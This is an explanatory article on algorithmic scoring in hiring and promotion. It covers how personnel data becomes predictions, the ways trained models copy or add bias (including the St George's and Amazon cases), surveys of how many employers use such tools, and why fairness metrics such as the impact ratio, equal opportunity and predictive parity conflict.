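# Algorithmic people analytics in hiring and promotion: bias, fairness metrics and employee data protection

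## How employers turn personnel data into predictions

People analytics, also called talent analytics or workforce analysis, is the statistical or machine-learning analysis of data about applicants and employees to inform decisions about them. An employer might use it to rank job applicants, estimate who will resign within a year, or choose candidates for promotion. *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the 1920s, when personnel managers did the work by hand. Simple regressions came into use in the 1970s as computerised personnel records spread. Machine learning followed around the 2010s and large language models in the 2020s.

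Applicants see only the part of the system that collects their information. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a typical case in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). A person submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system searches for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters the applicant. People with high scores may go on to an interview, while those who score below a set threshold can be rejected before a recruiter reads their application.

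### From separate systems to one table

Large employers tend to keep personnel data in several systems, each of which they bought for a purpose other than prediction.

| System | What it typically holds |
|---|---|
| Applicant tracking | CVs, answers to screening questions, test and interview scores, the stage at which each application ended |
| Core HR record | Date of birth, sex, address, job, grade, manager, start and leaving dates |
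| Payroll | Salary, bonuses, sick pay, deductions such as union dues |
| Performance reviews | Managers' ratings and comments, targets met or missed |
| Training | Courses, certificates, test results |
| Time and access logs | Working hours, absences, door-badge entries, log-ins |
| Email and calendar metadata | Who wrote to or met whom, and when, without the content |

To analyse records from several systems together, an analyst needs a key that appears in all of them, usually the employee number. The applicant tracking system gives each applicant a different number, so someone must also match applicant numbers to employee numbers for the people the company hired. The result is a single table with one row per person and one column per fact. It can show relationships that no single system shows, such as how a person's answers at application relate to the rating a manager gave two years later.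 An employer may be technically able to join these records without being legally allowed to.

A hypothetical employer receives 10,000 applications for 100 graduate jobs, a volume the ICO uses in one of its examples. The employer wants a score that predicts who will do well, and it has records on 2,000 people it hired in earlier years. It first chooses a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. Here the label is 1 if the person's manager gave one of the top two ratings at the first annual review, and 0 otherwise. The employer could instead have defined "does well" by sales, staying three years or promotion, and each would produce a different model. Some employers have no performance data to hand and use their own past hiring decisions as the label, so the model predicts which applicants the employer would have picked in the past.

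Once the label exists, each group has a *base rate*, the share of its members whose recorded outcome is positive. If managers gave a top rating to 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, the base rates are 60% and 50%. These rates describe the ratings managers gave, which may not reflect how well people worked.

The analyst then picks the columns to predict from. These can include only facts available when the decision is made, because a field filled in later, such as a bonus, would reveal the outcome in training and be missing for a real applicant. Some of the remaining columns will be *proxies*, seemingly neutral fields that carry information about a protected characteristic. A college name can carry information about ethnicity, and a career gap about sex.

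Training is the step in which an algorithm finds the weights that best reproduce the labels. One of the simplest methods, logistic regression, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3.0 + 0.5 × test score + 0.1 × years of experience − 0.4 × career gap

The weights here are made up, but the arithmetic is real. An applicant with a test score of 7, four years of experience and no career gap has z = 0.9, which gives a predicted 71% chance of a top rating. An otherwise identical applicant with a gap (coded 1) has z = 0.5 and a 62% chance. If the employer interviews only people above 65%, the second applicant misses out on an interview solely because of the gap. More elaborate models combine hundreds of columns in ways too complex to read from a simple formula, but they still produce one number per person. *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*,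 by Liu, Eaton and colleagues, describes hiring tools of this general form, which pool data about a candidate from several sources, apply weights from a predictive model and return one score.

An employer can test the model on past hires whose records it left out of the training data. The usual measure is *validity*, the correlation between the score and later job performance. A validity of 0 means the score predicts performance no better than chance, and 1 would mean performance rises in exact proportion to the score. The test can't include rejected applicants, because they never receive a performance rating from the company.

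In the last step, the employer decides who advances. It can set a cut-off, take the top few hundred, or show the score to a recruiter who may overrule it. Each method produces a *selection rate* for each group, the share of its candidates who advance. If 600 of 6,000 men and 300 of 4,000 women get interviews, the selection rates are 10% and 7.5%. Selection rates describe the employer's new decisions, unlike base rates, which describe outcomes already on file. The new decisions can also become training data. Liu and colleagues note that acceptances and rejections feed back into the algorithm, so an error in one year's selection can shape the next year's model.

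Human reviewers often play a smaller role than employers believe. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*, its March 2026 report, and concluded that many probably rely on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The employers took part voluntarily, so the finding cannot be used to estimate how common this is across the economy. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, the problem was most visible when employers rejected applicants, because reading every unsuccessful application would cancel the time saved by automation.

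### What the scores decide

Employers can use scores at several stages of hiring. For sourcing, the search for candidates before anyone has applied, Liu and colleagues describe tools that scan LinkedIn and other social networks for people who are not looking for a job but might take one. Screening then reduces the number of applications. The employers who talked to the ICO also scored behavioural games, psychometric tests, written answers and interview transcripts, and some analysed the language and tone of recorded speech to predict personality type. The ICO saw no employer using emotion detection on video. Once an employer has chosen a candidate, software can propose a salary range from data on similar jobs and applicants.

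For existing staff, each row of the table is an employee and the label changes. To predict resignations, an analyst might take everyone employed on 1 January, record what the systems held on that date, and label each person by whether they had left by 31 December. The analyst can also use payroll, time logs and email metadata, which the employer does not have for outside applicants. Qin and colleagues collect many such research models. One group of researchers used performance appraisals to identify "high-potential" employees, which can help a company plan promotions and succession to senior posts. Others used learning records and skill profiles from a Chinese technology company to recommend courses, or combined personal profiles, reporting lines and communication records to model how well a person fits the organisation.

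How an employer uses a prediction can matter as much as the prediction itself. A manager may offer a pay rise to one employee with a high resignation score but refuse another a place on a training course, seeing no point in training someone who is about to leave.

### Rules, trained models and language models

The software behind these scores comes in three kinds, and the evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

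Fixed scoring rules are the oldest method. A person writes the rules, such as giving two points for a relevant degree or rejecting anyone without the right to work. The ICO found employers using yes-or-no "kill questions" of this sort at the start of the hiring process. It does not count the result as an automated "decision" in the legal sense, because the system applies a static rule without evaluating anything. Anyone with access to a rule can read it and dispute whether the job requires it. But because the rules are not derived from data, they come with no evidence that they predict anything.

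Models trained on the employer's own records work as in the graduate example above. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025) separates research that uses a firm's internal data to predict job moves and departures from research that pools data across firms to study how workers move between them. A model fitted to one company's records reflects that company's ratings and mix of staff. A software vendor's model may be based on other employers' records, and good results for those employers don't guarantee good results for the buyer.

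A general language model is software trained on vast amounts of text that can follow written instructions. A recruiter, or a product built on such a model, gives it a job description and a résumé and asks for a score out of ten or a yes or no. The answer depends on patterns in the training text and the wording of the request, not on labels from the employer, and it can change when the vendor updates the model. Nobody has fitted the score to job performance, so its validity is unknown until the employer compares scores with results, even though it looks just like a score from a model trained for the task. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of generative AI in recruiters' workflows, sorted participants' accounts under headings that include AI agents completing a task, deference to the AI, and inconsistent or incorrect evaluations of candidates.

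Commercial products combine the three methods. A language model may extract facts from a résumé, a fixed rule may discard some applicants, and a trained model may rank the rest.

### How many employers use them

Estimates run from under a fifth of firms to nine in ten, and most of the spread comes from what the researchers counted.

The best official figure for the United States comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux et al., 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms use AI more. The Bureau asked whether the business had used AI "in any of its business functions" during the previous two weeks (NC Department of Commerce, *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*).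 Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a company that used AI only to screen applicants could fairly have answered no.

*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) lists human resources as one of 15 functions in the Bureau's supplementary questions. The three most common were sales and marketing (52% of adopting firms), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). At most 41% of adopters, or about 7% of all firms, therefore used AI in HR, a figure that would include uses such as drafting job adverts. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. The count may also miss informal use, since Bonney and colleagues found that workers sometimes use AI for tasks when their firm has not formally adopted it.

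*When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study of New Jersey employers, found that AI use was modest at every stage of hiring. It was highest in sourcing, lower in algorithmic decision support and lowest in collecting and assessing information about candidates. The same establishments used AI more for non-managerial vacancies than for managerial ones. The team's earlier survey of 233 mostly midsize and large organisations, from spring 2023, shows that having a tool is a poor measure of relying on it. The survey counted algorithmic tools that enhance or replace human judgement and excluded spreadsheets and junk-mail filters. By that definition, 62% of organisations had at least one tool, but only 18% of those always or often used AI to score or rank candidates, and 46% never did.

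HR staff report more use of AI. SHRM, a US professional body for human resources, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among employers with 5,000 or more staff, 60% used it in HR, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM did not weight the sample to match the economy, and its figures include typical uses such as interview scheduling and résumé parsing. Talent management, the area closest to promotion and succession, was among the least common uses. Judging by this survey, models of employees' careers seem to be more common in research papers than in companies.

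The highest figures cover an even wider range of tools. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It found that 90% of US firms, an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The 15 uses listed in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* range from work schedules to performance leaderboards but do not include hiring or promotion, and the software need not involve AI. Tools that evaluate workers, the closest category to promotion scoring, were used by 35% of firms in the European countries and 11% in Japan. Another often-cited statistic, that more than 90% of employers use software to filter or rank applicants, comes from a 2021 survey of executives by Fuller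 and colleagues. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) notes that this figure covers only employers that already had a recruitment management system.

Most firms probably do not score applicants with AI. But an applicant is more likely to be scored than the share of firms using these tools suggests, because large employers adopt them more often and, in the ICO's evidence, use them mainly for early-career posts and jobs that attract many applicants.

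### Treatment, impact and three questions

In discrimination law, *disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer sets a higher cut-off for women than for men. *Disparate impact* means harm to a protected group from a neutral-looking practice that the job does not justify. The career-gap weight in the graduate example could cause disparate impact if it lowers women's selection rate and career gaps have no bearing on the work. An employer can cause disparate impact unintentionally, even if it has no record of anyone's sex. European law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination.

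Any tool of this kind raises three questions: whether it treats groups fairly, how to measure that fairness, and whether the employer is allowed to use the data at all. The choice of measure matters because a tool can look fair when judged by its selection rates but unfair when judged by its errors.

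## How a prediction model copies, adds or removes bias

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) gave an influential account of how a trained model can cause disparate impact in employment without anyone intending it. They argued that an algorithm is only as good as its data, and that employers' data often reflect the prejudices of earlier decision makers. Six mechanisms should be considered separately, because a remedy for one can leave another unchanged or even make it worse.

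### Biased labels

An algorithm is trained as if every label were correct. Barocas and Selbst (2015) gave an example of the effect in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, their evidence to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. If an employer rates disabled workers below colleagues who perform equally well, a model trained on those ratings will predict that disabled applicants perform worse. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, call this perhaps the most important way to cause disparate impact by accident. The problem can arise whenever the label is somebody's opinion, such as a hiring decision, a manager's assessment or a customer's rating.

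Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 workers, and 500 in each group perform well. Supervisors rate group A correctly but record 40% of group B's good performers as failures. That removes 200 of B's 500 successes from the records, so B's recorded base rate is 30%, compared with 50% for A. A model trained on these records with group as its only input would predict a 50% chance of success for anyone in A and 30% for anyone in B.

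Most models use more information than this. Suppose everyone also took a skills test that predicts performance equally well in both groups. Half of each group passed, and 80% of those who passed truly perform well, compared with 20% of those who failed.

| Group and test result | Workers | Truly perform well | Recorded as performing well | Chance of success the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
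| A, passed | 500 | 400 | 400 | 80% |
| A, failed | 500 | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| B, passed | 500 | 400 | 240 | 48% |
| B, failed | 500 | 100 | 60 | 12% |

A pass means the same thing in both groups, but the model gives workers who passed an 80% chance of a good rating if they are in group A and a 48% chance if they are in group B. If the employer promotes everyone with a predicted chance above 60%, it promotes all 500 A workers who passed and nobody from B. The supervisors were only partly biased, since they still gave good ratings to 300 people in group B. Using the model with this cut-off excludes the whole group, so it adds to the bias the model copied from the supervisors.

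The usual check against held-back records would not reveal the error, because the same supervisors wrote those records. A second model, used for comparison, ignores group and promotes everyone who passed the test. Accuracy here is the share of the 2,000 workers for whom the decision matches the outcome.

| Model | Accuracy on the supervisors' records | Accuracy on true performance |
|---|---|---|
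| Uses group, promotes only A workers who passed | 75% | 65% |
| Ignores group, promotes everyone who passed | 74% | 80% |

If an employer chose the model that was more accurate on its own records, it would choose the wrong one. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't help, because the files could look exactly the same if only 300 people in group B had performed well and the supervisors had rated everyone correctly. To tell the two situations apart, the employer needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as sales figures or a second assessor who does not know which group a worker belongs to. Researchers have to establish from personnel records whether real supervisors under-rate particular groups, and by how much.

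An admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London copied bias from past selection decisions. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote it to do the first sift of applications. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), a British Medical Journal editorial, he analysed how the selection panel made its choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the school used it for all initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview, regardless of their academic record.

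In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, then the UK's race discrimination watchdog, found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin. The editorial concludes that the program reflected the panel's bias and added none of its own. The correlation is good evidence that the program copied most of the panel's behaviour. It doesn't prove that the program weighed race exactly as heavily as the panel did, because the correlation could be that high even if the two disagreed about a few dozen applicants, and 60 is only 3% of the total. The case also predates the routine use of machine learning in hiring, and Franglen set the program's rules himself.

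### Outcomes only for the people hired

Rejected applicants never receive a performance rating, so a model can learn only from the people hired. Those hired are not a random sample, because whoever chose them often knew things that were not recorded in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the *selective labels* problem. In their example, a manager feels threatened by very competent women and hires only women who interviewed below average.

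Suppose that half the men and half the women interview well, and that 80% of good interviewees and 40% of poor ones go on to succeed, whatever their sex. The manager hires men of both kinds but only the women who interviewed badly. The recorded success rate is then 60% for men and 40% for women. Since the database has no interview scores, a model trained on it will wrongly link the gap to sex or to anything correlated with it, even if every performance rating is accurate.

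The model would instead overrate the next women to apply if the manager had hired only women who interviewed well, because their recorded success rate would be 80%. Promotion data has a similar gap, because nobody sees how an employee who was passed over would have managed a team. One remedy, which researchers have tested on hiring data, is to select some people the model is unsure about and see how they do.

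### Proxies that survive deletion

In the promotion example, deleting the protected field would prevent bias if the skills test were the only other column, but not if the table also contained a proxy for group. Suppose 90% of group B and 10% of group A attended a certain college, which has no effect on performance. Among people who passed the test, a model without the group column would predict a 51% chance of a good rating for those who attended the college and a 77% chance for those who did not. With the same 60% cut-off, the employer would promote 450 people from group A and 50 from group B.

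Proxies in real data can also be useful predictors, which makes them harder to give up. Barocas and Selbst told the Commission that Evolv, a company whose software predicted which employees would leave, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Evolv dropped the field because housing in the United States is segregated, so distance can be closely tied to race, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strong such a correlation must be before an employer should worry, or how useful a field must be to justify keeping it. A long commute may really make people more likely to quit, so a model that uses distance may be correct and still lower a group's selection rate.

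Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is the best-known example of proxies in hiring, though far less is on record about it than about St George's. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. They said a team had been building the software since 2014. It had 500 models for different jobs and locations, and scored candidates from one to five stars. The models were trained on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges.

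Engineers neutralised those terms, but the sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. One source recalled that the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random.

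Dastin does not say what label the models were trained to predict, so we can't conclude that they copied sexist hiring decisions. A shortage of women among past applicants might have been enough to produce the same result. The report also doesn't give the size of the penalty or the number of women who lost an opportunity because of it. Amazon told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

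### Thin data on small groups

If a company has records on 1,000 men and 20 women in a job, and about half of each group succeed, it can estimate the men's success rate to within about 3 percentage points, but the women's only to within about 22. Training a model on these records tends to make the problem worse, because training minimizes total error and the 20 women contribute little to that total.

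A model also disadvantages a small group if different things predict success for its members. Barocas and Selbst imagine a job in which a few older employees excel but have different credentials from the many younger employees who also do well. The model will mostly learn to value the younger employees' credentials. These records are accurate, unlike the supervisors' ratings, but they include too few people from the small group, perhaps because the employer discriminated in the past or, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, because women avoid applying to a firm with a hostile workplace.

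### Measuring opportunity instead of ability

Some data fields mainly measure the opportunities a person has had. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that records where applicants went to high school but not how well they did there. American high schools are still highly segregated by race, and minority students attend worse ones on average. A model given only the school will rank a strong student from a bad school the same as weaker classmates. Adding grades would allow the model to rank the strong student higher. In this case, collecting more data reduces the bias, while deleting a field would not.

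Employers may not want to pay for that data. They can look up the reputation of an applicant's college for free, and Barocas and Selbst expect many to keep relying on it, even if it is a poor measure of job skills. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious colleges at lower rates, so these employers will wrongly pass over them more often.

Performance figures can have the same flaw. A salesperson's past sales depend partly on which clients a manager assigned, so a promotion model that relies on sales may favour whoever got the best clients. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research by Glover and colleagues in a French grocery chain, where minority workers were less productive under managers who scored higher on a test of implicit bias. Those managers interacted less with minority workers, who then put in less effort. The productivity figures could be accurate, and a model trained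 on them might correctly predict lower output under those managers, but the company could not learn from the model that changing the managers' behaviour would raise output.

### Feedback

Once an employer's selections become training data, the way bias grows depends on the label. If the employer in the promotion example predicts performance, it promotes nobody from group B and so never learns how they would have done in the senior job. The old ratings remain its only evidence about them. If the label is the employer's own past choices, bias grows more directly. A model that chooses nobody from group B replaces a panel that chose 30% of them, and the next model is trained on those choices, in which group B's selection rate is zero. Where many employers use the same tool, an applicant can be affected by the same error at each of them.

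People who see the score may also help make it come true. In an experiment by Word, Zanna and Cooper, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe, white interviewers sat further from black applicants and spent less time with them. In a second round, trained interviewers treated some white participants the same way, and observers rated those participants' answers as worse. A manager who expects little of a low-scoring recruit could cause the poor performance the model predicted, although the experiment involved no algorithm.

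### The case for algorithms

Kleinberg and colleagues accept that models can go wrong in most of these ways, but argue that people go wrong in the same ways and are much harder to catch. They cite an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The result is strong evidence of discrimination overall, but it can't establish why any particular employer ignored a résumé. The employer may lie about the reason or may not know it.

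An algorithm offers more to examine. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the *trainer*, the procedure that learns from past records, from the *screener*, the scoring formula it produces. Once people have chosen the label, the available columns, the training sample and the training procedure, the screener follows mechanically, so an investigator can concentrate on those choices. For example, if a firm trained its model to predict punctuality and says it values punctuality most in staff, years of its performance reviews and promotion decisions may contradict that claim.

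The investigator can also run experiments that would be impossible with a human manager. They can change a single fact about an applicant and score the application again, or retrain the model with a different label to see how the selection rates change and estimate how much a fairer choice would reduce predicted performance. If an outside expert can build a much more accurate model from the same data, the firm may have deliberately built a bad one.

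A model can even correct for a biased manager, provided that its label is sound. In another of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, a firm predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The ratings are informative for men, but the managers give every woman the lowest mark. If the firm deletes the sex column, the model has to treat the ratings the same way for everyone, so it preserves the managers' bias and underestimates the women. With the column and enough data, it can learn to ignore the ratings for women. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination law often aims to prevent this kind of use of a protected characteristic. They also simulated college admissions with data on American teenagers, and found that a model with access to race could admit substantially more black students at the same average grades than one without it. This evidence is about students,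 and an employer would need a performance measure as dependable as grades.

These checks require the firm to store its data, label and model and to let outsiders test them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that it does, and argue that the law should require it. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Vendors have commercial reasons to keep their models secret, and some systems change too quickly to reconstruct an earlier version. The argument fits a general language model poorly, because the employer chose no label for it and usually can't see its training data. In that case, re-running applications may be the only one of these checks left.

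*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that check. Most of the researchers work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm. They used language models to write résumés for 100 fictional candidates, then produced nine variants with altered signals of traits such as sex, age or disability. They ranked the candidates for five jobs with a model meant to resemble commercial ones. Changes in score stayed within the researchers' tolerance, as did the share of candidates who kept their place on the shortlist. Results were borderline for two other measures, how far candidates moved in the ranking and how well it put qualified people first. One borderline result was for the unaltered baseline, so a warning from such a test is not always a sign of bias.

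A clean result can also be misleading. In the college example, the model has no group column, so switching a worker's group and scoring again would change nothing. The model would pass the test even though the employer promoted 45% of group A and 5% of group B. To find the problem, the tester would have to change the college too, or compare selection rates.

Barocas and Selbst are less hopeful that scrutiny will lead to correction. They argue that there is often no obvious way to remove the effects of past discrimination from the records. US employers can defend a practice that causes disparate impact by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Evidence that the practice predicts performance helps them do so, and these models are designed to find such correlations. Barocas and Selbst therefore conclude that Title VII, the main US law against employment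 discrimination, could appear to permit a model whose correlations come from prejudice. They assume that courts will judge a model by the employer's own flawed records and that nobody can easily prove the correlations spurious.

The disagreement depends largely on whether a better measure of performance exists. If a firm has reliable sales figures, an investigator can use them to expose biased ratings, as Kleinberg and colleagues propose. If the firm has only supervisors' ratings, an investigator with full access sees the same misleading files that the employer had.

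Recording protected characteristics helps reveal bias only if someone also checks how they affect the scores. At St George's, these characteristics were on the screen. In the blog post *A racist episode*, Joe Collier (2020), one of the two lecturers who reported the program, recalls passing an office in November 1986 and asking the administrator at the computer, William Evans, to enter an applicant as male and Caucasian. The score was 19, good enough for an interview. When the same applicant was entered as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37, which meant rejection. This was a single application, recalled 34 years later, and Collier changed sex and race together, so the scores don't show how much each mattered. But the test took only moments, and the school had been using the program for four years. A senior committee had reviewed it beforehand and seen nothing wrong. When Evans raised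 concerns in 1984, his line manager told him to keep the matter confidential.

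## Fairness metrics and why they conflict

Collier's check at St George's compared two scores for a single applicant. An auditor judging a tool that scores thousands of people has to compare groups, and different comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for the same job. A candidate is "good" if the records count that person as a success. The recorded base rates are 50% for A and 30% for B, so A has 500 good candidates and B has 300. The employer's tool accepts 80% of the good candidates and 20% of the poor ones in each group.

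| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates accepted | 400 of 500 | 240 of 300 |
| Poor candidates accepted | 100 of 500 | 140 of 700 |
| All candidates accepted | 500 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 |
| Share of accepted candidates who succeed | 80% | 63% |

The example includes an outcome for every applicant, but a real employer learns how applicants perform only if it hires them. It can therefore calculate some of the metrics below easily and only estimate others.

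### What each metric compares

In the formulas, P(selected) is a group's selection rate, and P(selected given good) is the rate among its good candidates only.

| Metric | Condition | What it protects | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | P(selected) ÷ the highest group's P(selected) is at least 0.8, under the four-fifths rule | A group's access to jobs, with some tolerance for differences | 0.76, fails |
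| Equal selection rates | P(selected) is the same in every group | A group's access to jobs, whatever its recorded performance | 50% and 38%, fails |
| Equal opportunity | P(selected given good) is the same in every group | A good candidate's chance of selection | 80% and 80%, holds |
| Equal error rates | P(rejected given good) and P(selected given poor) are each the same in every group | All candidates, against a tool that makes more mistakes about their group | 20% for both errors in both groups, holds |
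| Predictive parity | P(good given selected) is the same in every group | The reliability of a selection as a sign of later success | 80% and 63%, fails |
| Calibration | P(good given score s) = s in every group, for every score s | The meaning of a score | Depends on the scores behind the decisions |
| Counterfactual fairness | The decision about a person would be the same if the person belonged to another group | An individual, against a worse decision caused by group membership | Impossible to tell from these counts |

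A calibrated score can fail predictive parity, even though the two criteria look similar. Suppose a score accurately forecasts applicants' chances of success in both groups, and the employer selects those who score above 60%. If most of the people selected from group A score about 90% and most of those from group B score about 65%, roughly 90% of the people selected from A will succeed, compared with roughly 65% of those from B.

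Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness in a 2017 paper of the same name. To test for it, an analyst must change both the group field and any facts that group membership influences, such as the college in the promotion example, then score again. This requires a causal model, a diagram of which facts influence which others, and two analysts with the same data can draw different diagrams.

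### The arithmetic behind the conflict

Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of its good candidates whom the tool accepts, and f the share of its poor candidates whom the tool accepts. Out of every 100 applicants, 100p are good and the tool accepts 100pt of them. Another 100(1 − p) are poor and the tool accepts 100(1 − p)f of those. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of success among the people selected:

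good selected ÷ poor selected = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [t ÷ f]

For group A, this is 1 × 4, or four successes for each failure, a success rate of 80%. For group B, it is 3/7 × 4, or about 1.7 successes for each failure, a success rate of 63%. The tool's accuracy affects the result only through t ÷ f, which is 4 in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rates.

Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), a statistician, published this identity in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, which is about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. She arranged it to isolate the rate of wrong acceptances, where v is the share of selected people who succeed:

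f = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × t

Suppose the share of candidates who would succeed, called the base rate, differs between two groups. If a tool selects the same share of good candidates from each group, and the same share of those selected succeed, then it must select different shares of the poor candidates. This conflict disappears in the narrow cases where base rates are equal or the tool never accepts a poor candidate, since everyone selected then succeeds in both groups.

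A group's selection rate is pt + (1 − p)f. If two groups have the same t and f, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (t − f), which here is 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 percentage points. When base rates differ, a tool can have both equal error rates and equal selection rates only if t equals f, which means it is no better than a lottery.

When an employer corrects one fairness metric, the others change too. The next table keeps the decisions about group A the same and changes those about group B. In the second and third rows, the employer selects extra people at random from the 620 group B applicants the tool rejected.

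| Aim | Selected from B | Impact ratio | Selected B candidates who succeed | Good B candidates accepted | Poor B candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 380 | 0.76 | 63% | 80% | 20% |
| Pass the four-fifths rule | 400 | 0.80 | 60% | 81% | 23% |
| Equal selection rates | 500 | 1.00 | 50% | 84% | 35% |
| Predictive parity and equal opportunity | 300 | 0.60 | 80% | 80% | 9% |

The last row requires a tool that is better at identifying poor candidates in B than in A. It satisfies two of the metrics, but the impact ratio falls to 0.60, which equals the ratio of the base rates. Even a better tool could not achieve predictive parity in the third row, because group B has only 300 good candidates. If the employer takes 500 people from that group, at most 60% can succeed. There is also a legal obstacle, because US law has barred employers since 1991 from using different cut-offs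 on employment tests by race or sex.

A related theorem applies to scores before anyone turns them into decisions. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, good candidates have the same average score in every group, and poor candidates have the same average score in every group. They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly. They also proved that a score can nearly meet all three only if it is close to one of those exceptions.

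If a share p of a group's candidates are good, the group's average score is pg + (1 − p)b, where g is the average score of good candidates and b is that of poor candidates. If the score is calibrated, this average equals the base rate p, so pg + (1 − p)b = p, which rearranges to b = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − g). When two groups have the same g and b but different p, the equation can hold for both only if g = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction.

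In the worked example, a calibrated score would give accepted candidates 80% in group A and about 63% in group B, and rejected candidates 20% in A and about 10% in B. Good candidates would then average 68% in A but 52% in B, although the tool accepts the same share of good candidates in both groups. Neither proof depends on software, so a panel of human interviewers faces the same limits.

### If the 30% is wrong

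In the earlier promotion example, biased supervisors also recorded a 30% success rate for a group in which half the workers performed well. If the same thing happened here, group B has 500 good candidates, and the records wrongly list 200 of them as poor.

Suppose the tool cannot distinguish those 200 from the other people recorded as poor, so it accepts 20% of them, or 40. In total, it accepts 280 of B's 500 truly good candidates. A truly good candidate therefore has a 56% chance of selection in B and an 80% chance in A. The auditor's equal error rates measured how closely the tool agreed with the supervisors.

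Predictive parity is misleading in a different way, because the records overstate the gap between the groups. The true success rate of the people selected from B is 280 out of 380, or 74%, so the gap with A is 6 points instead of the recorded 17. An employer that reacted to the recorded gap by selecting fewer people from B would make the unfairness worse.

The impact ratio is calculated without the ratings, so it is 0.76 whether or not they are accurate. This makes it the hardest of these metrics for a biased supervisor to distort, but it also can't reveal whether the ratings are biased. If the true base rates are both 50%, an accurate tool could satisfy every group comparison in the table at once, and better measurement would remove the conflict. If the 30% is accurate, the conflict is real. B's members may, for example, have had worse training or been given worse clients, and error rates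 don't account for that history.

### The first round of this debate

Psychologists had most of this debate about fifty years ago over college and employment tests. In *Test Bias* (1968), Anne Cleary defined a test as biased if a single line predicting performance from test scores is consistently too high or too low for one group. Her definition is closely related to calibration because it requires the same score to predict the same performance in every group. Cleary applied it to black and white students' grades at three integrated colleges. At two, she found no significant difference between the groups' prediction lines, and at the third, the common line predicted slightly higher grades than black students earned.

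Robert Thorndike argued in *Concepts of Culture-Fairness* (1971) that a test could pass Cleary's check and still exclude many members of a lower-scoring group who would have succeeded. This can happen when groups differ more on the test than in performance. He proposed that the number selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. The tool in the worked example is unfair to group A by that standard, because it selects one person for every good candidate in A and 1.27 for every good candidate in B. A complaint based on the impact ratio would instead be that the tool is unfair to group B.

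Nancy Cole's *Bias in Selection* (1973) proposed instead that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group. Computer scientists now call this condition equal opportunity, and the tool in the example meets it. Petersen and Novick (1976) showed that Thorndike's and Cole's conditions can each be restated in terms of rejection and failure instead of selection and success, and that an employer will not generally satisfy both versions. They recommended that employers state how much they value each outcome, such as a good hire or a missed candidate, and choose the rule with the best expected result. The debate faded without agreement on a definition of fairness.

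### How 80% became the threshold

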